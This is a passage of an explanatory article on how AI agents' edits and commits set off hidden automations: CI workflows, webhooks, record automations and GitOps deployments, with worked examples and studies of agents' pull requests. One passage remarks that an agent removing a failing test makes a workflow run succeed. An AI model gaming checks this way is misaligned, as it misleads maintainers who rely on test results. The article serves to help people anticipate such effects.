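# Automations set off by AI agents' actions: deployment pipelines, webhooks and event subscriptions

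## Events, triggers and subscribers: what can follow an agent's action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software. It may edit a customer record, upload a file, or push a commit (a saved set of changes) to a code repository. In many organisations, other programs react to these changes. A push may start tests and then a release, and a changed field may trigger an email to a customer. Staff set up many of these reactions for their own convenience before anyone gave an agent an account, and they usually run the same way whoever makes the change.

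An *event* is a recorded change, such as a push, an upload or a field edit, that other software can react to. A *trigger* is a rule that starts an action when a given event occurs and certain conditions hold. In their 1999 survey *Active Database Systems*, Paton and Díaz call this an event-condition-action rule and give an example from a database of shareholders. The event is an update to the total value of someone's holdings, the condition is that the new value is zero, and the action deletes the shareholder from the main table and adds a row to a separate one. The rule would also delete the shareholder from the main table if a clerk entered zero as a temporary placeholder.

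A *subscriber* is a program or service on the list to be notified of an event. A *webhook* is an HTTP request that one service sends, when an event occurs, to an address that another service has registered. A *consumer* is a program that reads messages from a queue, topic or event bus, which all pass messages between programs that aren't directly connected. In software work, the reaction to an event is often a *CI workflow*, a set of automated jobs (tests, builds, releases) that a code host such as GitHub runs in response to events in a repository. Some of these jobs end in a *deployment*, which puts a new version of code or configuration into use. Business platforms have *record automations*, rules or flows that run when someone creates or edits a record. A *hidden effect* is a change that an agent's action causes but the response to the action does not report.

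### One price correction, step by step

Suppose an online shop keeps its prices in a file in a git repository, and the file lists a kettle at 93 euros instead of 39. An employee asks an agent to fix the typo, and the agent changes one line.

| Step | What happens | What the agent can observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call | The agent pushes a commit that changes one line of the price file | All of it |
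| Response | The code host accepts the push and confirms the new state of the branch | The confirmation |
| Event | The code host records a push to the main branch | Nothing further in the response, though the host's documentation describes such events |
| Trigger | A rule for pushes that touch the price file starts a CI workflow, which copies the new price into the shop's product database | The rule, if the agent opens the workflow file in the same repository; the run, if the agent asks for its status |
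| Second automation | The edited price field starts a record automation that writes to every customer with the kettle on a wish list | The automation, but only with an account on the shop's platform and permission to list what runs there |
| Outside effect | Customers read that the kettle is 58 per cent off | Nothing |

The correction was right, and each automation did what its owner built it to do. But the shop has still advertised a discount from a price it never meant to charge, and no later commit can recall the emails. If a webhook on the same price field also sends the new figure to a reseller, the reseller controls what its software does with it.

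*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain similar to the invented kettle example, built in ServiceNow, a platform on which companies manage equipment, user accounts and support requests. The test system contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In the paper's example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to a user whose clearance is high enough for both. One workflow lowers a user's clearance by one level when that user has more than three items. The lower clearance starts another workflow, which takes away any item that now requires more clearance than the user has, but the agent receives only success messages.

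Gupta and colleagues also tried giving agents an audit log, which lists each database change by table, column, old value and new value. Such a log would have shown the lost clearance, but only after the fact and without the rule that caused it. They add that audit logs are slow and costly to provide and often require elevated access, so an agent in a real company may well have to work without them.

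### Loose coupling and its price

The code host in the kettle example leaves the emails out of its response because it has no information about them. Software designers did this on purpose. *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe*, by Eugster, Felber and colleagues, describes the standard arrangement. Subscribers register their interest with an event service, publishers send their events to the same service, and the service delivers them to the interested subscribers. The service keeps the list of subscriptions and never sends it to the publishers.

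Eugster and colleagues divide the resulting separation into three parts. With decoupling in space, publisher and subscriber hold no reference to each other, and neither has a count of how many others take part. With decoupling in time, they need not be running at the same time. With decoupling in synchronisation, the publisher carries on without waiting for anyone to react. This matters a good deal to an agent, because a success message can arrive before the first reaction has begun. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a catalogue of messaging designs, calls the extreme case "fire-and-forget", in which the originator sends a message, expects no answer, and needs no information about how many recipients there are or what they do.

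Event subscriptions let teams extend a system without asking one another's permission. An article in ACM Queue gives the example of a shopping cart that publishes an event when a product is added and an invoice that subscribes to that event and updates itself. The cart's code doesn't refer to invoices. *Programming Without a Call Stack* (Hohpe, 2006) describes a new order that sets the warehouse and the finance system to work separately, with shipping beginning once both have reported. The warehouse may also alert procurement that stock is low. No single program directs the whole sequence, so a team that wants to add a fraud check can subscribe to new orders without changing the order system.

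When one component calls another directly, a reader of the source code can follow the call to its result. With events, as the programmer and author Martin Fowler points out in *Event Collaboration* (2006), the links exist only in configuration data, possibly in several places. Fowler uses a hospital as an example of what can go wrong. One rule postpones an operation when a pre-operative test raises a doubt, and another releases the operating room when an operation is postponed. Both rules are sensible, and whoever wrote the first had no reason to think about room bookings. But together they mean that a doctor who reviews the test a few minutes later and decides to go ahead may find the room already booked, with a patient who has fasted for nothing.

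A decade later Fowler, in *What Do You Mean by “Event-Driven”?* (February 2017), summarised a meeting of senior developers from the consultancy Thoughtworks, who had found that they meant quite different things by "events". The pattern that matters most here is event notification, in which a system sends messages to notify other systems of a change in its own domain and depends little on the response. Fowler warns that when a logical flow runs across several notifications, no program text describes that flow. Notes on a talk he gave the same year, *goto martin fowler* (2017), add that the only way to understand the overall behaviour is therefore to observe the running system. Observation may help an engineer trace a fault, but it is little help to an agent that has to decide whether to make the edit in the first place.

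Fowler's essay also warns about events that work as "passive-aggressive" commands, in a passage that Arkency's *Passive aggresive events* (2017) quotes. A system announces that something has happened, but its designers expect the recipient to carry out a particular action and should have sent an explicit command. Many fields in business records work the same way. Setting an order's status to "approved" appears to describe the order, but in many companies it is the instruction to ship. An agent that updates statuses to match the facts may therefore be issuing instructions, even though nothing in the field's name indicates this.

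In *Event-driven = Loosely coupled?*, Hohpe (2024) thinks that enthusiasts oversell event-driven design. Hohpe attributes most of the decoupling to the publish-subscribe channel and little of it to the use of events. The decoupling also works in only one direction, since new recipients don't affect the sender but a change at the sender still reaches every recipient. An agent making an edit is at the sender's end. Hohpe compares this with a recipient list, where someone must add each new recipient to the source or to a central component. The rules in Amazon's EventBridge service work like such a list. Hohpe considers the extra step a loss of flexibility, but it helps an agent find out who will react, because a person or program with the right permission can read a central list.

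### When the reaction arrives

Other software can receive notice of a change in two ways. In push delivery (unrelated to a git push), the source sends a message when the event occurs, as with a webhook. In polling, the other program checks for changes at intervals. Paton and Díaz illustrate the difficulty of polling with a railway that wants to add coaches to a train when the number of spare seats a month ahead falls below a threshold. Checking too often wastes money, and checking too seldom means that coaches are added after the railway has turned passengers away. Polling is still common. Many *GitOps controllers*, programs that keep a running system matching the files in a git repository, check the repository every few minutes. Some also carry out *pruning*, the deletion of running resources that are no longer in the repository. A program that polls does not need to register as a subscriber,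 so even a complete list of subscribers may not include it.

Delays have other sources too. Gupta and colleagues describe ServiceNow's business rules as acting immediately on the database, while its workflows may go through many steps and several systems. A subscriber that was offline may receive its messages when it reconnects. Paton and Díaz list rules triggered at a fixed time, at regular intervals, or a set time after an earlier event, such as ten days after a sale of shares. An agent that checks one minute after its edit and finds everything in order has ruled out only the quick reactions.

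Some rules also wait for a combination of events. Paton and Díaz describe operators that fire when an event occurs *n* times within an interval, or when an expected event does not occur. Making one edit as a test before making the other forty may therefore not reveal what the full set will trigger. The clearance workflow in ServiceNow similarly does nothing until the user has more than three items.

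### The triggering graph and the blast radius

A *triggering graph* is a directed graph whose nodes are events and automations and whose arrows show which can start which. The kettle example needs five nodes:

```
P → W → F → M
        F → H

P  push to the main branch (event)
W  CI workflow that copies prices to the database (automation)
F  change to a product's price field (event)
M  email to customers with the product on a wish list (automation)
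H  webhook to the reseller (automation)
```

The idea comes from research on databases with automatic rules. *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* (1999) belongs to a line of work that used such graphs to identify sets of rules that are certain to stop running. If the graph has no cycle, the rules cannot keep triggering one another forever.

The *blast radius* of an action is everything the action can change or reach, directly or through what it sets off. On the graph it is the set of nodes that can be reached by following arrows from the action's own event:

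R(*a*) = { *v* : a directed path leads from *a* to *v* }

For the push, R(P) = {W, F, M, H}. An employee who corrected the price directly in the product database would start at F and reach only M and H. An arrow means "can start", so the set may include more than what happens on a given day. If the correction had raised the price, for example, the condition on the email automation would have failed and M would not have run, but M would still belong to R(P). The set may also be too small if an arrow is missing. That is the more serious error, because it can result in a few thousand emails, while too large a set only results in an unnecessary check.

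Other writers attach the phrase to different graphs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation among language-model agents, cites methods that count every resource a subject can access in a graph of permissions. That count would miss the harm in the kettle case: the agent had no right to email customers, but the record automation did, and the agent's edit was enough to start it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that vets repairs which a language model proposes for failing services, and turns the blast radius into a number:

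B(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum runs over all services *s* within *d* steps of the one under repair, where *w*(*s*) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1 and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the estimated probability that the repair will degrade it. GuardedAct sets *d* at 3, because in a pilot study the effects further out made up less than 2 per cent of the total degradation. Such a cut-off suits outages if they weaken as they spread, but an email does not weaken with distance. The email automation is three steps from the push and the customers' inboxes are four, so the inboxes fall outside the cut-off.

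### Readable, listed and unrecorded triggers

How much of the graph an agent can draw depends on where people recorded the triggers. *Readable* triggers are in files that the agent can already open. The workflow that copies the shop's prices has a readable trigger, because its definition is in the same repository as the price file.

*Listed* triggers appear in an interface that requires permission to view. They include the event service's subscriptions, record automations on a business platform and, on most code hosts, a repository's webhooks. An agent with an ordinary account that requests the list may get an error, or a list that omits whatever the account cannot view. The incomplete list is more dangerous than the error because it looks complete.

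*Unrecorded* triggers leave no trace anywhere the agent can look. A partner's script that polls the price page every night is unrecorded, and so is whatever the reseller's server does after the webhook arrives. The shop's list of webhooks contains the reseller's address but doesn't show what the server does next. Which category a trigger falls into depends on the account, so an agent may be unable to see a list that an administrator can. One chain can also include all three kinds of trigger. In the kettle example, the workflow is readable, the email automation and the webhook are listed, and the reseller's repricing is unrecorded.

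Employees face the same graph and manage without a full map of it. Someone who has worked at the shop for two years probably remembers the last time a price correction was announced as a sale, or sits near a person who does. That knowledge covers some triggers that no file or interface would have revealed. An agent usually starts a task without this knowledge. So does a new employee, but they work slowly enough for a colleague to object after the third odd email, whereas an agent can finish forty edits before the first delayed reaction.

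An agent also tends to treat a success message as evidence that nothing has gone wrong, when the message confirms only that the call went through. Gupta and colleagues found in tests that language models were poor at foreseeing such chains. They suspect that the agents fail less because they ignore instructions than because they can't trace the link between an action and the system's hidden reaction. But an agent can read every workflow file in a repository before making a one-line change, which few employees would bother to do, and it can check the listed triggers just as thoroughly if someone gives it permission.

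## Which CI workflows a commit will start

GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in CI service, reads workflow definitions from a repository's `.github/workflows` directory. The files are in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. Each file describes a workflow's jobs and has an `on` block that lists the events that start it. By reading these triggers, an agent can work out most of what a commit will run before pushing it. What runs also depends on which copy of the file GitHub reads, what the commit message contains and whose credential is used to push.

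### Step 1: list the events

One commit can produce several events. Pushing it to a branch creates a `push` event, and also a `create` event if the branch is new. If the branch already has an open pull request (a proposal to merge it into another branch), the push also creates a `pull_request` event with the activity type `synchronize`. Merging the pull request creates a `pull_request` event of type `closed` and a `push` event on the branch that receives the changes.

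A workflow that lists `pull_request` without specifying activity types runs only for `opened`, `synchronize` and `reopened`, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. A merge, a new label or an edited title does not start it. For most other events, every activity type starts the workflow unless the file names particular ones.

GitHub does not run workflows on `pull_request` activity while the pull request has a merge conflict. It also creates no events for tags (fixed names for particular commits, often used to mark releases) when someone pushes more than three at once. If an agent pushes four release tags in one command, GitHub may therefore accept all four without starting a release.

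A push does not start scheduled workflows, but a merge can change what they do on their next run, because they always run on the latest commit of the default branch, usually `main`. GitHub disables scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity. A commit that changes the schedule line of a disabled workflow re-enables it if the commit's author has write permission.

### Step 2: find the copy of the file that counts

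Different branches can hold different versions of the same workflow file. According to GitHub's *Workflows*, GitHub searches the workflow directory of the commit or branch associated with the event, and some events also require the file to be on the default branch.

| Event | Copy of the workflow file |
| --- | --- |
| `push` | The one in the pushed commit |
| `pull_request` | The one in a trial merge of the two branches |
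| `pull_request_target` | The one on the default branch |
| `workflow_run`, `issues`, `issue_comment`, `schedule` | The one on the default branch |

To predict which workflows a push will start, an agent has to read the workflow files as they will be after its edit. If it adds a workflow with `on: push` to a scratch branch, pushing that file starts the workflow without a merge or review. For a pull request, the trial merge may contain a workflow that a colleague added to `main` after the agent created its branch. An agent that reads only its own branch will miss that workflow.

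`pull_request_target` is a variant of `pull_request` that can give a workflow the repository's secrets, such as passwords and access keys. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe only because the workflow comes from the default branch and not from the pull request. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub took the workflow file from the pull request's target branch until 8 December 2025, and attackers exploited old copies left on other branches after maintainers had fixed the default branch. An agent working from older documentation will check the wrong file whenever a pull request targets a release branch.

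### Step 3: apply the filters

A workflow can limit its events by branch, tag and file path. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* sets out how these filters combine:

- Under `push`, a branch filter applies to the branch that receives the push. Under `pull_request`, it applies to the branch that would receive the merge, so `branches: [main]` covers every pull request into `main`, whatever name the agent gave its own branch.
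- A `push` workflow with only a branch filter ignores tags, and one with only a tag filter ignores branches. With neither, it runs for both.
- A `paths` filter needs one matching file. A `paths-ignore` filter blocks the run only if every changed file matches, so a single settings file in a documentation commit is enough to start the workflow.
- If a workflow has both a branch filter and a path filter, both must pass. GitHub does not check path filters when someone pushes a tag.
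- Order matters within a list. A pattern that begins with `!` excludes what an earlier pattern included, and a later pattern can include it again.

The list of changed files also depends on the event. For a push to an existing branch, GitHub compares the branch before and after the push. For a pull request, it compares the latest version of the branch with the point where the branch last synced with its target, so the list always includes every change in the pull request.

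### Step 4: check the commit message and the credential

A commit message that contains `[skip ci]`, `[ci skip]`, `[no ci]`, `[skip actions]` or `[actions skip]` stops the workflows that `push` or `pull_request` would otherwise start. According to GitHub's *Skipping workflow runs*, the latest commit's message determines whether a pull request's workflows are skipped. Ending the message with two blank lines followed by `skip-checks: true` also works. None of these instructions affects workflows started by `pull_request_target`. If the repository requires one of the skipped checks, the check stays "Pending" and nobody can merge the pull request until someone pushes a commit without the instruction.

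An agent can trigger this rule by accident, for example by quoting `[skip ci]` in the message of a commit that documents it. A squash merge, which combines a branch's commits into one, can also copy their messages into the new commit, so a `[skip ci]` meant for a rough draft may reach `main` and stop the release.

The credential matters as well. Each workflow run receives a built-in access token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If a run uses this token to push a commit or add a label, the resulting event normally starts no new run, even when another workflow's `on` block matches. GitHub designed the rule to stop workflows from restarting one another by accident, and lists two exceptions:

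- `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, events that exist to start workflows on request, always create runs.
- When a run opens, updates or reopens a pull request, the matching `pull_request` workflows are created but wait until a person with write access approves them.

The exception for pull requests dates from June 2026. Before then, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026), these pull requests started no CI workflows, and people could accidentally merge them untested.

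Pushes made with a personal access token, or with a token from a GitHub App (an integration with its own identity and permissions), start workflows as usual. Two agents can therefore push identical commits with different results if one works inside a workflow with the built-in token and the other works on a developer's laptop with the developer's token. Workflows on pushes by GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot, wait for approval unless an administrator has turned that requirement off. GitHub introduced this option in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

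### Step 5: read the conditions on each job

A workflow can start without running any jobs, because each job may have an `if` condition, which GitHub evaluates after the event has passed the filters. In one of GitHub's examples, a workflow starts whenever anyone labels an issue, but its one job runs only if the label is "bug". GitHub has no separate event for a merge, so a workflow that should react to merged pull requests starts on `closed` and uses a condition to check whether the pull request was merged.

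A job with a `needs` line waits for another job to succeed. A job with an `environment` line waits for a reviewer if an administrator has set one for that environment. The workflow file names the environment, but the reviewers are listed in the repository's settings.

### Step 6: follow the runs that start other runs

With the `workflow_run` event, one workflow starts when another begins or finishes. The second workflow's file refers to the first by name, so an agent has to search the workflow files for that name as well as for the event it is about to cause. A workflow that waits for `completed` starts whether the earlier one succeeded or failed, unless a condition checks the result. The later workflow can also use secrets and write permissions that the earlier one did not have, even if the earlier one was a harmless-looking test run. GitHub allows no more than three levels of chaining,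 so if workflows A to F each wait for the one before, E and F never run.

A job in one workflow file can call a reusable workflow in another file, possibly in another repository. The called workflow runs as part of the caller's run and receives the caller's event data, so a condition inside it that tests for a push refers to the push that started the caller. GitHub now allows up to ten levels of nesting and fifty calls in a single run, so working out what a one-line edit will start can require reading many files.

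### Three workflows and one commit

Suppose the online shop's repository has three workflows, all already on `main`. `Test` runs the test suite unless a push changes only documentation. `Infra` previews the effects of a network change and, after a push to `main`, applies it. `Announce` posts "Network updated" on the shop's status page when `Infra` finishes.

```yaml
# .github/workflows/test.yml
name: Test
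on:
  push:
    paths-ignore: ['docs/**']
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - run: ./test.sh
```

```yaml
# .github/workflows/infra.yml
name: Infra
on:
  pull_request:
    paths: ['infra/**']
  push:
    branches: [main]
    paths: ['infra/**']
jobs:
  plan:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - run: ./plan.sh
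  apply:
    needs: plan
    if: github.event_name == 'push'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - run: ./apply.sh
```

```yaml
# .github/workflows/announce.yml
name: Announce
on:
  workflow_run:
    workflows: [Infra]
    types: [completed]
jobs:
  post:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - run: ./announce.sh "Network updated"
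```

An agent with a developer's personal access token changes `docs/setup.md` and `infra/network.tf` in one commit, pushes it to a new branch, `fix-network`, and opens a pull request into `main`. A colleague then merges the pull request.

| Action | Test | Infra | Announce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push to `fix-network` | Runs, because one file is outside `docs` | Does not run, because the branch is not `main` | Does not run |
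| Open the pull request | Does not run, because it has no `pull_request` trigger | Runs `plan` and skips `apply` | Runs when `Infra` finishes |
| Merge into `main` | Runs | Runs `plan`, then `apply` if `plan` succeeds | Runs when `Infra` finishes, even if `apply` fails |

The status page therefore reports a network update as soon as the agent opens the pull request, before anyone has reviewed it. Whoever wrote `announce.yml` probably had only merges in mind. An agent that checks only the files that contain `push` or `pull_request` will miss the problem, since `announce.yml` contains neither.

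If the agent then corrects a spelling mistake in `docs/setup.md` and pushes again before the merge, `Test` does not run because this push changes only documentation, but `Infra` runs because the pull request as a whole still includes the network file. A second announcement of the update also appears on the status page.

Whether a merge starts a workflow also depends on the credential used. If a workflow merges the pull request with the built-in token, the push to `main` starts no workflows. The network file on `main` then contains a change that `apply` has not made, and the next person to edit anything under `infra` will apply both changes at once.

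### GitLab's rules and its simulated pipeline

GitLab groups jobs into a pipeline and by default reads them from a single file in the commit, `.gitlab-ci.yml`. It makes, for each job, most of the decisions that GitHub makes for each workflow. A job can have a list of `rules`, and the first rule that matches determines whether GitLab adds the job to the pipeline. A separate `workflow` section determines whether GitLab creates a pipeline at all.

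A GitLab rule with `changes` works like a path filter but treats new branches differently. When someone pushes a new branch with no merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), GitLab has no earlier version to compare it with, so it treats every `changes` condition as true. A branch that changes only documentation may then run the infrastructure jobs on its first push and skip them on the second. GitLab also treats these conditions as true in scheduled and manual pipelines. The `compare_to` setting avoids this by naming a fixed branch to compare with.

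The main file can also include files from the same repository, another project or a web address. GitLab fetches them when it creates the pipeline, so a job can change without any commit to the agent's repository. Jobs can start child pipelines in the same project and pipelines in other projects. A child pipeline may take its definition from a file that an earlier job generates, so the definition can't be read until that job has run.

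GitLab partly makes up for this with its lint interface, which checks a configuration for errors. With the `dry_run` option, it simulates creating a pipeline for a chosen branch. It can return the complete configuration, with included files merged in, and a list of the jobs GitLab would create. An agent can therefore have GitLab apply the rules instead of working them out itself. But GitLab simulates a push, so jobs that run only for merge requests do not appear. The simulation also has no list of changed files from a real push, so it may include jobs that the agent's actual edit would not start. Because no job runs, it can't show child pipelines that jobs would generate. It is still a better starting point than GitHub's pages on triggers, which describe no comparable request.

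### Checking workflows on a developer's machine

The best-known local tool for GitHub users is `act`, which reads the workflow files and runs their jobs in containers (isolated environments) on a developer's computer. It can list a repository's jobs with the events that start them, and it accepts a file of made-up event data for testing conditions. But it selects workflows mainly by event name, so a branch or path filter may still stop a listed workflow from running on GitHub. The user also has to supply the secrets and settings that GitHub normally provides.

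Because `act` reimplements GitHub's behaviour, it can become outdated. An old commit to the tool, *fix: align github.ref to GitHub Action*, makes `pull_request_target` refer to the pull request's target branch, which was GitHub's rule until December 2025. Anyone still using that version will get the wrong answer for a pull request into a release branch.

`act` executes the steps unless the user asks for a dry run. An agent that used it with working credentials to find out what `infra.yml` does would change the network.

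`actionlint` is safer because it does not run anything. It catches misspelt event names, incompatible filters and faulty expressions in conditions. A misspelling can prevent a workflow from ever starting. But `actionlint` reads only workflow files, not commits or events, so it cannot determine whether a particular edit will start a workflow.

### Where prediction from files fails

Some decisions depend on values that exist only during a run. Many repositories use an action (a reusable step) called paths-filter, which checks the changed files after the workflow has started and then enables or skips particular jobs. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, one use is running integration tests or deployments only for the components that changed. The `on` block of such a workflow may match every push, while a later step determines what to deploy. Conditions can also use the output of an earlier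 job or a variable from the repository's settings, neither of which is in the repository's files.

What a commit starts can also depend on files in another repository. A reusable workflow may be in a private repository that the agent cannot open. If a workflow calls it by branch, such as `main`, rather than by a fixed commit, its contents can change between the agent's check and its push. Some organisations also require pull requests to pass workflows that they keep in a central repository. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches workflow files for steps that call coding agents. According to the paper, the tool may miss agents called through external reusable workflows or composite actions, which bundle several steps into one, and it misses workflows that exist only on branches other than the default.

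Path filters are unreliable for very large changes. If a push contains more than 1,000 commits, or if GitHub times out while comparing the files, the workflow runs regardless of the filter. If the comparison lists more than 3,000 files and none of the matching files is among the first 3,000, the workflow does not run. GitHub's syntax reference has given this limit as 300 files, so an agent may have learned the lower figure. Agents can easily produce changes of this size, for example by reformatting a whole codebase. If such a commit also contains a real change to a deployment file, the deployment may never start, and no error appears.

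A workflow can also be inactive even though its file is in the repository, because users can disable it in GitHub without deleting the file. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026), a study of how projects use GitHub Actions, describes a repository with 13 workflow configurations, only 2 of which had any record of a run.

External CI systems may not need a workflow file. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) explains that each new commit on a pull request sends an event to every GitHub App that the project has installed with write permission, which may then start its own tests. Other CI services learn of pushes through webhooks. An agent can find some of these systems by looking at the checks on recent commits that changed the same files, which also reveal workflows that no longer run. This method is quick, but it misses any system that has not reported a result before.

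Automations can also depend on one another without any declared link. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an example from the repository of Microsoft's .NET runtime. Every 12 hours, one workflow has an agent investigate CI failures and file issues about them. Another has an agent read those issues, attempt repairs and open draft pull requests. A commit that breaks a test there can therefore lead to a new pull request many hours later, even though the push started neither workflow.

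### Studies of agents' pull requests in CI

Agents also edit CI workflows, though not often. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 8,031 pull requests from 1,605 GitHub repositories in which one of five coding agents had changed a YAML file. Of 711,923 file changes, 7,817 affected CI configuration, or about 1.1 per cent. (The 3.25 per cent in the paper's abstract is the share for all YAML files.) Of the CI changes, 96.77 per cent concerned GitHub Actions.

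Ghaleb also found that maintainers merged 67.77 per cent of pull requests that changed CI files and 71.80 per cent of those that did not. Across 99,930 workflow runs, 75.59 per cent succeeded when the agent had changed GitHub Actions files and 74.87 per cent when it had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. That may be too generous, because a successful run shows only that the jobs finished without an error. If an agent removes a failing test from a workflow, the run succeeds. The `pull_request` event uses the trial merge's copy of the workflow file, so the agent's edits already apply to the run that checks them.

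In *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) took data from the same collection of agents' pull requests, AIDev, but reached a very different ranking. They counted 61,837 runs that agents' pull requests triggered and that ended in success or failure.

| Agent | Runs in Shah and colleagues | Success in Shah and colleagues | Success in Ghaleb, without and with CI changes |
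| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 180 | 94.44% | 64.12%, 64.00% |
| Copilot | 14,179 | 93.28% | 68.77%, 74.75% |
| Devin | 43,852 | 77.43% | 81.26%, 83.16% |
| Cursor | 3,031 | 72.39% | 79.10%, 83.13% |
| Claude | 37 | 64.86% | 72.36%, 78.44% |

Codex comes first in one study and last in the other. Part of the reason may be that Ghaleb's figures include cancelled runs, while Shah and colleagues left these out and kept only runs they could trace to the agent. They also had only 37 runs for Claude and 180 for Codex, too few for their figures on those two agents to mean much. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing an agent, and both cover models from 2025 that their makers have since replaced. Shah and colleagues also found that workflows succeeded less often in repositories with more agent pull requests (a rank correlation of −0.34). They suggest that agents may be making CI less reliable,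 but busy repositories may have stricter or more fragile tests.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied the riskier case in which one pull request changes both the application and the files that build or deploy it. They analysed 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, in repositories with more than 100 stars. About 4.5 per cent of the agents' pull requests changed both. They matched each of these with an application-only pull request by the same agent, similar in size, location, language and whether it included tests.

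In the larger of the two datasets, mixed pull requests took a median of 13.13 hours longer to merge, or 3.24 times as long. Maintainers may have been checking infrastructure changes more closely, but not in every case. Between 43.1 and 56.2 per cent of agents' mixed pull requests, depending on the dataset, had no outside review, and these merged in a median of less than 31 minutes. Among contributors without write access, the odds of a human review were 63.7 per cent lower for agents than for people.

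The evidence on whether infrastructure files are reviewed more often is mixed. When agents' pull requests included such files, the review rate rose from 47.5 to 53.1 per cent in one dataset and fell from 52.5 to 36.2 per cent in the other. The larger dataset also lacks file lists for 94.5 per cent of Claude Code's pull requests, so little can be learned from it about that agent. Matching also cannot rule out that maintainers merge mixed changes without review when they look trivial. Still, a large share of these edits reached the main code without a second person reviewing them, and each one could have altered which workflows every later commit starts.

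A commit may also start another agent. Ogenrwot and colleagues searched more than 196,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found that 6,345 had at some point run coding agents from their workflow files, or at least had files set up for it. The share was 7.9 per cent among repositories less than a year old and 2.6 per cent among older ones. Most of the workflows were for reviewing code or sorting issues, and only 5.7 per cent were for writing code. Searching for the agents' official actions misses many of these workflows, because the share of new ones that used such an action fell from 73.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The researchers estimate that 44 per cent of repositories that adopt agent workflows have none left a year later, so an agent should read the files again before each push instead of relying on notes from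 an earlier task.

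## Merges that change production: automatic deployment and GitOps

An agent's merge can reach customers in two ways. It can start a build and release, either in a CI workflow or at a hosting company, or a GitOps controller can find the new commit on its next check and apply it. A release job runs once and stops, but a GitOps controller keeps comparing the running system with the repository, so it can also reverse changes that people make outside the repository.

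### Hosting that deploys every push

Vercel, Netlify and Render host websites and web services. A customer connects a repository and names a production branch, usually `main`. Every later push to that branch, including a merge, starts a build that replaces the live site if it succeeds. Vercel and Netlify also build pull requests as previews at separate addresses. But some teams run database migrations (changes to a database's structure) in the build command. If the preview has the production database's password, an agent's push to a scratch branch can alter the live site's database.

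The hosting company keeps the connection to the repository in its own settings, so a repository without workflow files may still deploy on every push. Files such as `vercel.json`, `netlify.toml` or `render.yaml` are a clue, but a site that needs no special settings may have none of them. Deployment records on earlier commits are a better guide. Failing tests may not prevent a release. Render, for example, waits for CI checks only if the customer has chosen that setting.

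These hosts keep earlier builds, so an employee can restore one in seconds. On Vercel, this also stops new builds from going live until someone turns automatic promotion back on. If an agent pushes a fix before then, the build will succeed but customers won't see it.

Companies with large systems build their own pipelines, which can take longer. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* gives the times for the change behind its outage of 11 December 2024. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters (groups of machines), using Kubernetes software to spread programs over each cluster. The day before the outage, engineers had tried a new monitoring service on a staging cluster (a test copy of production) and found no problems.

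| Time (Pacific) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:23 pm | Engineers merge the change, which starts the deployment pipeline |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The pipeline applies the change to all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers begin to notice; engineers identify the cause |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

The merge took 28 minutes to reach the first cluster, which left ample time to reverse it, but nobody had a reason to. The new service overloaded the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that administers a cluster, which programs relied on to look up one another's addresses. Stored copies of the addresses kept everything working at first but expired over about 20 minutes, so the alerts came 22 minutes into a 29-minute rollout. An agent that checked customers' services 45 minutes after making this merge would have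 found nothing wrong.

### One cycle of Argo CD and of Flux

Argo CD and Flux are the best-known GitOps controllers for Kubernetes. Both read manifests, files that describe the objects a cluster should contain, such as a program, a network address or a storage volume. In Argo CD, an Application object links a directory in a repository to a place in a cluster. Flux uses a GitRepository object to fetch the files and a Kustomization object to apply them. Teams often keep the manifests for these objects in git as well, so a single file may control hundreds of others.

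Argo CD first detects a change by polling the repository. Its *Automated Sync Policy* gives a default interval of 120 seconds plus a random delay of up to 60. (Another edition of the manual gives a flat 180 seconds, so the longest wait is the same.) `flux bootstrap`, the command that installs Flux and connects it to a repository, sets an interval of one minute. A webhook from the code host removes most of the wait. GitLab's *Setup ArgoCD webhook* records a plan by the company's engineers to add one so that merges take effect immediately. According to Flux's *Setup Webhook Receivers*, a webhook makes Flux as fast as a push-based pipeline. Argo CD's *Git Webhook Configuration* explains that Argo CD treats the contents of these messages as untrusted and uses the messages only to trigger a refresh, so a forged one only makes the next check happen sooner.

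Many repositories hold templates, which the controller next renders into finished manifests with a tool such as Helm or Kustomize. A template that is missing two characters can still render without an error, as happened at Skyscanner.

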